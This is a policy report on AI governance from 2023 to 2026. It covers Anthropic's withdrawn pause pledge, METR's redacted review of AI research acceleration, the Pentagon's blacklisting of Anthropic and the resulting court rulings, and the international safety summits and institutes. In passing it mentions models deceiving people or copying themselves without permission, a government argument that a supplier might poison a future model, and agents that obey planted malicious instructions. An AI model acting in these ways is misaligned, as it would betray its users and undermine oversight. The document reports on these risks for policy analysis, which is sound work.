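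The claim about safety research is weaker. In 2023 Anthropic expected to keep serving its customers during a pause and to use its existing models to develop safeguards for the next model. A company that stopped for two months would still have its researchers, its revenue and a model close to the frontier, though after two years it might have none of them. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 each lasted two weeks or less, and it complained about the cost but remained a leading developer. So the argument is much stronger against a long pause than a short one, and the 2023 pledge could have required either.

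The argument also works only for a company that is more careful than its competitors. Most AI companies' leaders probably believe their own company is, and they cannot all be right. If every company goes ahead to keep less careful competitors from taking the lead, none will stop, including the one that should. The 2023 footnote was meant to block this reasoning.

### Was the pledge ever a constraint?

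Critics of the change can argue that the pledge never constrained Anthropic, since the company would have kept an easy promise anyway and dropped this one when it became hard to keep. The level 3 protections are a partial answer, since Anthropic built them under the pledge and has kept them. But the pledge never stopped a model that Anthropic badly wanted to release, and the board could always amend the policy. The pledge seems to have been good at getting the company to pay for moderately expensive safeguards, but it failed before it required a larger sacrifice.

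Anthropic's defenders reply that the pledge had begun to do harm. A company that must pause when it declares a threshold crossed has a reason not to declare it, and if it doesn't, the public gets a misleading picture of the risk. Williams and Freund give this as one of Anthropic's justifications for the rewrite, and the difficulty over Opus 4.6 shows how much judgement such a declaration involved. The new policy only reduces that incentive, because crossing the remaining threshold can still trigger an outside review and, in some circumstances, a delay.

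Dropping the pledge may also weaken the promises of other companies, many of which modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that some will now use Anthropic as an excuse to drop their commitments without adding roadmaps or risk reports. Anthropic's decision does not change the laws that drew on these frameworks, and the company keeps a separate document for its legal duties.

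Williams and Freund, who give their own views rather than the Centre's, reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but then grew more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They think it could have paused and fallen behind, used the escape clause while claiming that its models added little risk, or dropped the pledge openly, and that the last option was the most honest. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They think Anthropic would cause less outcry by saying in a Risk Report that the danger is too high and then defending the release than by breaking a pledge.

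They also think Anthropic could have promised more with little sacrifice, such as a minimum budget or staff for its roadmap goals, and that if the problem is that no company can realistically act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Both criticisms seem right. A promised safety budget would cost Anthropic money, but it would not leave the frontier to a careless competitor, so the argument against pausing alone does not apply to it.

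### METR's redacted assessment

Anthropic now publishes its reasoning instead of promising to stop, so it matters whether outsiders can check that reasoning. In the first review, METR (2026) examined the February Risk Report's section on AI that automates research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but did not agree that the report had shown this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

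Anthropic then gave METR far more access. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that from mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied internal data and interviewed employees. The data included training metrics, the scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

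In findings published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for much of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

That estimate is close to the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold. In August, Anthropic had said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from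 one of the private indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed. Even if Cotra is right, Anthropic would not have to delay anything unless it was also clearly ahead or all its close competitors were demonstrably safe.

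Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that material was redacted and state which findings depended on it. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration, which is very important for predicting what happens next.

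Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that might help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable safety concern for a company that thinks its competitors are less careful, but any company would also want to keep such details from its competitors. An outsider cannot tell which motive was behind a particular cut. The secrecy is more harmful because METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence, and other experts might have read it differently.

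METR's access was still a gain for safety work. Anthropic seems to have granted it voluntarily, since it had not declared the threshold crossed, and METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important point. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and wants Congress to subpoena the full version. Lawmakers could then read the evidence without revealing it to other developers, provided they kept it confidential.

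### The stock market listing and the November statement

Anthropic raised new funding in February 2026, the month it dropped the pledge, though the timing does not show that investors wanted the pledge gone. When METR's findings came out, the company was planning to go public later in November, in what Chan and Huamani reported could be the biggest stock market debut ever. A pause would now cost more people money, and their reaction would show in the share price the same day. The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to arranging its finances so that it could survive a pause, but version 3.0 contains no such commitment.

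On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the withdrawal of the pledge. According to The Next Web, the signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. People with such different aims are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do, so the statement is better evidence of lost trust than of support for a pause.

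The facts behind the accusation are mostly undisputed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and METR found that Anthropic itself was speeding up. Someone who accepts the argument against one company pausing alone will see no contradiction, because a company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Anthropic could make that position more believable by naming the terms on which it would stop, such as which competitors would also have to stop and how each would check the others. The clause in its policy on competitors with strong safety measures comes closest to this, but it leaves Anthropic to judge whether their evidence is good enough.

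## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop military prototypes of their models for work ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". Seven months later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, because the company would not drop two restrictions that had always been in its terms for military customers.

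### The two exclusions

The fullest account of the negotiations is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. Lin ruled for Anthropic, but the two sides agreed on most of what had happened and mainly disputed what it meant.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill their targets without a human decision.

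Anthropic could not enforce either exclusion technically, and it could not see what military users asked Claude to do. Google employees raised the same problem about Google's own contract in April 2026. A breach would have given Anthropic legal grounds to end its contract, but only if Anthropic had learned of the breach.

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that a model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company said that dropping its limits on these uses would erode its founding purpose.

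In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order appeared in a section of his memo headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, a special clause for Anthropic would have required an exception to Hegseth's order.

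Two incidents made the talks harder. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Anthropic said at a meeting in December that the military could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of the exclusions. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael took it as claiming a right to approve operations. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company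 had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic's revised pause policy took effect. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from national security systems. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. This second threat was hard to reconcile with the first, because it implied that national defence required Claude.

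Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted his order to all federal agencies and called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". Agencies that depended on Claude, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to replace it.

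About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google, which hold Pentagon cloud contracts, from selling Claude even to civilian customers such as hospitals.

Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they never reached a deal. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

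### OpenAI, xAI and the "minimal refusal rates" document

On the evening of 27 February, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff that soon leaked. He was not a neutral judge, because Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI.

OpenAI amended the agreement within days, after heavy criticism, to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentional" matters because Anthropic had worried, among other things, that an AI system would gather more about Americans than anyone intended. xAI accepted "all lawful use" terms for classified work with no public dispute, which fits Hegseth's remark to Amodei that other suppliers never raised such concerns.

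Developers train their models to refuse some requests, so a model may decline to help with a use that the contract permits. The Pentagon wanted fewer of these refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. This version expanded the 2025 prototype deal and called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded contract with the same version number.

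OpenAI says that the document was an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that it rejected the clause, and that the final contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

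The retraction is plausible, because the two parties to the contract should know what they signed and government offices do sometimes release the wrong file. But both parties had reason to be embarrassed by the clause, and the retraction came at a convenient time. Publishing the signed contract would show whether it included the clause. Either way, the Pentagon asked for the clause three weeks before it broke with Anthropic.

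An agency can have innocent reasons for wanting fewer refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used an ordinary commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. A military analyst who studies nerve agents might have the same trouble. The Intercept's copy is heavily redacted, so it is hard to tell whether the Pentagon had such cases in mind or wanted something broader.

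### Why there were two court cases

The government designated Anthropic under two laws on the same day. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Congress wrote one for the Pentagon alone and the other for purchasing across the federal government. Challenges under the broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, and each court could rule on only part of the dispute.

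| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, for Pentagon purchases | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Other actions under review | Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
| Early ruling | Lin blocked all three actions on 26 March | The court refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
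| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |

The practical result has changed little since April. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, reports that Anthropic is excluded from Pentagon contracts and that defence contractors cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work, though they can use it for other work and other agencies can buy it.

### The California ruling

Lin's March injunction restored the situation that existed before Trump's post. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon could still change suppliers by lawful means.

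In August, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She relied heavily on the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". The only written analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memo was dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced its conclusion.

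The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. It noted that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that the government acted only when Anthropic refused the term. Lin was not persuaded, because the two exclusions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and raised Anthropic's clearance, and nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers.

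She also found that the designation did not meet the terms of section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or maliciously subvert a system. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might instead poison a future version. They conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, but said the difference was that they no longer trusted the company.

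Lin ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, since the company could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence. It came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Anthropic lost one argument, that Trump had no constitutional or statutory power to give the order.

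### The D.C. Circuit ruling and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

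Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Rao joined. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He found it irrelevant that Anthropic had no remote switch, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon cannot keep using old models that are "trapped in amber".

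The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It judged any failure to give advance notice harmless, because the Pentagon sent its evidence on 19 March and Hegseth considered Anthropic's reply before rejecting it on 3 June.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words around it in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

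The two courts agree more than the headlines suggested. Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, since it is a narrower law. The courts disagree about motive, and the evidence on that is mixed. A refused contract term can explain why the Pentagon dropped Claude, but not why the Treasury and the housing finance regulator had to drop it too, or why Hegseth wanted contractors to stop buying it for unrelated work. Those broader measures look much more like punishment, and only Lin had to rule on them.

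On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The government has appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

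### Who should limit lawful military operations

The Pentagon mainly argues that an unelected supplier should not dictate how it fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). On this view, Anthropic's exclusions were unnecessary and only gave a supplier a say in how the law applied.

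There is also a practical argument that commanders have to know a system will work when they need it. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's side. The point has force even if Anthropic would never sabotage anything, because two honest people can disagree about whether a drone counts as autonomous if it picks its own target after an officer approves the general area, and a contract lawyer should not be the one to settle that question during a battle.

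But this is an argument for choosing another supplier. Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon could do so, as did Lin in her order, and Thayer accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". The dispute was over whether the government could also label the company a security threat. The constitutional objection is that a government with that power can frighten other contractors into silence. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the designation threatened to discourage professional debate about how the technology might be misused.

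The safety case is narrower. Engineers who built a model may know better than its buyers where it fails, so a supplier who advises against a particular use may be technically right. Anthropic's argument about reliability should weaken as models improve and eventually no longer apply, but its argument about surveillance would remain because more capable models would make surveillance easier. Parnell's assurance does not fully address that concern, because some people would consider it mass surveillance to profile Americans from purchased data, even if doing so is lawful.

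Katsas's reasoning also applies to other AI companies. They all retrain their models and can change how they behave, so a future defense secretary in a dispute with OpenAI could use the same definition. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of the uncertainty this creates for contractors. CCIA has an interest in limiting the government's power over technology companies, but its concern follows fairly directly from the opinion.

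### What refusing cost

Michael told reporters that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other models, and that it expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, the targeting system, had switched months earlier. Michael said its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, but he had led the break with Anthropic and would probably have praised the replacements anyway. He argued more convincingly that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model, whoever supplied it.

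The size of Anthropic's losses is less certain. The 2025 contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. While seeking an injunction, Anthropic forecast to Lin that if every measure took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has already cost it billions in lost business, but gives no breakdown. According to the court record, one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the company.

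Anthropic nevertheless grew, and by November it was preparing to go public. Government lawyers cited its rising revenue and valuation as proof that the designation had done little harm. Lin gave that argument little weight because her injunction had blocked most of the measures within a month. The company's growth therefore shows that it could withstand losing the Pentagon as a customer, but nobody knows whether it could also have withstood losing every company that does business with the Pentagon. That risk remains, since lawyers were advising contractors after the September ruling to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

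Anthropic's refusal also brought it allies it would not normally have. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google supported it in briefs to the D.C. Circuit. Many of these briefs defended free speech or fair procedure, which does not amount to endorsing limits on military AI. The briefs and the jump in app downloads after the refusal suggest that Anthropic's reputation improved among people who followed the dispute, but they are poor evidence of what voters in general thought.

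The government still had some dealings with Anthropic. In April the company gave agencies access to Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and White House officials held what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks with Amodei. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos. A supplier with something the government badly wants can evidently refuse some demands and keep part of the relationship, but few AI companies have that much leverage.

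Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally in the same week that it alone refused the Pentagon. The two decisions can be reconciled, because a pause would have slowed Anthropic's research while its competitors continued, whereas losing a military customer did not keep it from training the next model. However, its argument against acting alone does apply to the effect of the refusal. The Pentagon had a replacement within hours, so Anthropic kept Claude out of the two uses without preventing anyone from pursuing them with another model.

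No competitor's known agreement kept Anthropic's two exclusions intact. Google's mentions both uses, but apparently not in binding terms. OpenAI kept the most, through its contract's wording on surveillance and its control over its own safety mechanisms. That control might let OpenAI train a model to refuse a request that the contract allows, but how much it matters depends on what the signed contract says about refusals.

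## Government safety institutes, summits and the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2026

On 21 February 2026, three days before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, a global AI summit closed in New Delhi. It was the fourth in a series that Britain started in 2023 so that governments could act together against dangers from advanced AI. The governments there adopted a declaration about sharing AI's benefits that left out catastrophic risk.

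| Summit | Severe risks named | Governments that signed | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Nothing in the declaration |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; not China | To set risk thresholds and withhold any model they could not keep below them |
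| Paris, February 2025 | Only a general call for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | Dozens of countries, including China; not the US or UK | The Seoul frameworks fell due |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US, China, the UK and the EU | To share data on how people use AI and to test it in more languages |

### Bletchley and Seoul

The governments at Bletchley Park used strong language but committed themselves to very little. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, names cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas of most concern and lists loss of control over a model as a danger alongside misuse. The governments agreed to develop shared evidence and to write policies suited to their national circumstances. They also agreed to consider a "pro-innovation" approach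 to regulation, so the summit series accommodated commercial demand from the beginning. Getting the United States and China to sign the same warning was probably the main achievement.

Ministers went into more detail in Seoul six months later. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) includes their statement, which describes a model deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris, but the Paris declaration contained no thresholds.

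Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, made the firmest promises of the summit series in Seoul. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA database, 2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and name the thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. The UK government highlighted the most demanding promise, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

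The companies chose their own thresholds, though, and could change their approach later if they publicly explained why. The Seoul text made no exception for cases where a competitor was careless, but Anthropic added one to its own policy within five months, and OpenAI did the same in April 2025. Both published their changes, so they arguably kept to the letter of the text while removing the part that could have hurt them most. If only twelve companies in the world had a safety framework by December 2025, at least four of the sixteen signatories still lacked one ten months after the deadline.

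### Paris and the G7

President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to present France as Europe's leader in AI. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the event as dominated by competition between the major powers. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was so vague, and Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

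The American and British governments both refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, and objected to the EU's rules on privacy and online content. A British spokesman complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests Britain was defending what it had started at Bletchley. That may be generous, since siding with Washington also had diplomatic advantages. Still, because the two governments refused for such different reasons, the list of signatories is a poor guide to who cared about safety.

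In June 2025 the leaders of the G7 (2025), a group of large industrial democracies, issued a statement on AI and prosperity. They promised to speed up AI adoption by governments and small businesses and to meet AI's demand for electricity. The dangers they named were strain on power grids and the risk that poorer countries would miss out. Kraus (2025) pointed out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the word "safety" does not appear in the statement. Two years earlier the G7 had asked developers, in a voluntary code, to test whether their models could help with biological weapons or copy themselves.

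Kraus attributes much of this change to the Trump administration. The administration distrusted international regulation, and some Republicans suspected that "AI safety" was a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Allies who were arguing with Washington over tariffs and Ukraine had little reason to start another quarrel over AI. But Kraus points out that France had begun planning its summit well before Trump's election, and that by 2025 governments could see AI earning money and helping Ukraine's drones destroy Russian aircraft.

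### New Delhi

The Indian summit was the first in the series held in a developing country. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the accompanying financial "boost" at $200 billion. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, considered the event as much a trade fair as a diplomatic venue.

*AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reproduces the New Delhi Declaration. Its signatories came closest to the Bletchley warning when they noted that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remained important. They endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared library of optional testing tools. Bhavsar counted 88 endorsements. Within days, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU, while Vikaspedia's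 *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* reports 91 countries and organisations.

The United States could sign this text because it required nothing. "We totally reject global governance of AI," White House official Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi.

Companies also made new promises at the summit. *The Big Picture*, an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among those that undertook to improve how they measure AI's economic use and how they evaluate it across languages and cultures. This work is useful, and testing in more languages may reveal weak safeguards, but the companies did not repeat the Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model. Their executives still spoke of danger. Altman told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and warned of a global totalitarian regime.

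India's choice of subject was defensible. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, welcomed a summit that treated welfare and happiness as serious matters. Most of the governments present will also never regulate a frontier developer. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, observed that almost all frontier AI development takes place in the United States and, to a lesser degree, China, so other countries have little leverage. If so, the stronger wording of 2023 may not have restrained anybody either.

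### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that the government funded with £100 million in early 2023. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change". Its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, which was roughly true, since the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had included both safety and security in its scope.

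The institute did drop bias and freedom of speech from its remit, although it had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections to the change. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He also added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

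Kyle's letter is also the best early evidence that the institute kept its original concern with loss of control. He wrote that governments must consider possible danger "from the models themselves", not only from people who misuse them.

The institute's later work supports his view. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists autonomous behaviour and AI's influence on people among the subjects studied, along with hacking, chemistry and biology. In mid-2026 the institute published work on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and a test of whether a model discloses that it is an AI when a user asks. An institute devoted to crime and terrorism would probably not have produced that test.

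In a recent evaluation, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. Two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So if a developer discovers a dangerous hacking ability in its newest closed model, defenders may have half a year or less before an open-weight model with a similar ability is permanently available online.

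The AI Security Institute's staff grew, though the dates are uncertain. On an older web page, the institute claimed more than 30 technical staff and "priority access to top models". A later page lists more than 100 staff, under an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute's chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and Yoshua Bengio sits on its advisory board.

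The money was flat for a while and then jumped. The department responsible, DSIT, planned to spend £66 million on the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, or

4 × £60 million = £240 million

in total. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, equal to two years of that budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the increase to security incidents during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic. The government also promised £100 million for a laboratory to guard against biological threats. Even so, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented protection from threats as one part of a package that would also spread AI's benefits and help British AI companies grow.

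The institute is part of DSIT, which also promotes AI. On the day the institute was renamed, DSIT announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services, while the institute continued to test Anthropic's models. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The institute's conflict is less serious because it does not license anything, but that also leaves it with less power.

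### The American centre

The United States set up an AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department in November 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before release. That autumn, the institute helped launch an international network of such institutes.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its purpose. The institute had been organising cooperation with foreign testers. Kraus quotes an additional task, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

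The centre continued testing models. The Commerce Department made it the industry's main point of contact for voluntary tests, focusing on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as leading American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. This is a real safety finding, but it also suits a government that wants the world to buy American AI, so an unflattering report on an American model would be better evidence of the centre's independence.

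### The EU's postponement

The EU went further than either country by passing a law, the AI Act of 2024. The act bans a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It also regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan, and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

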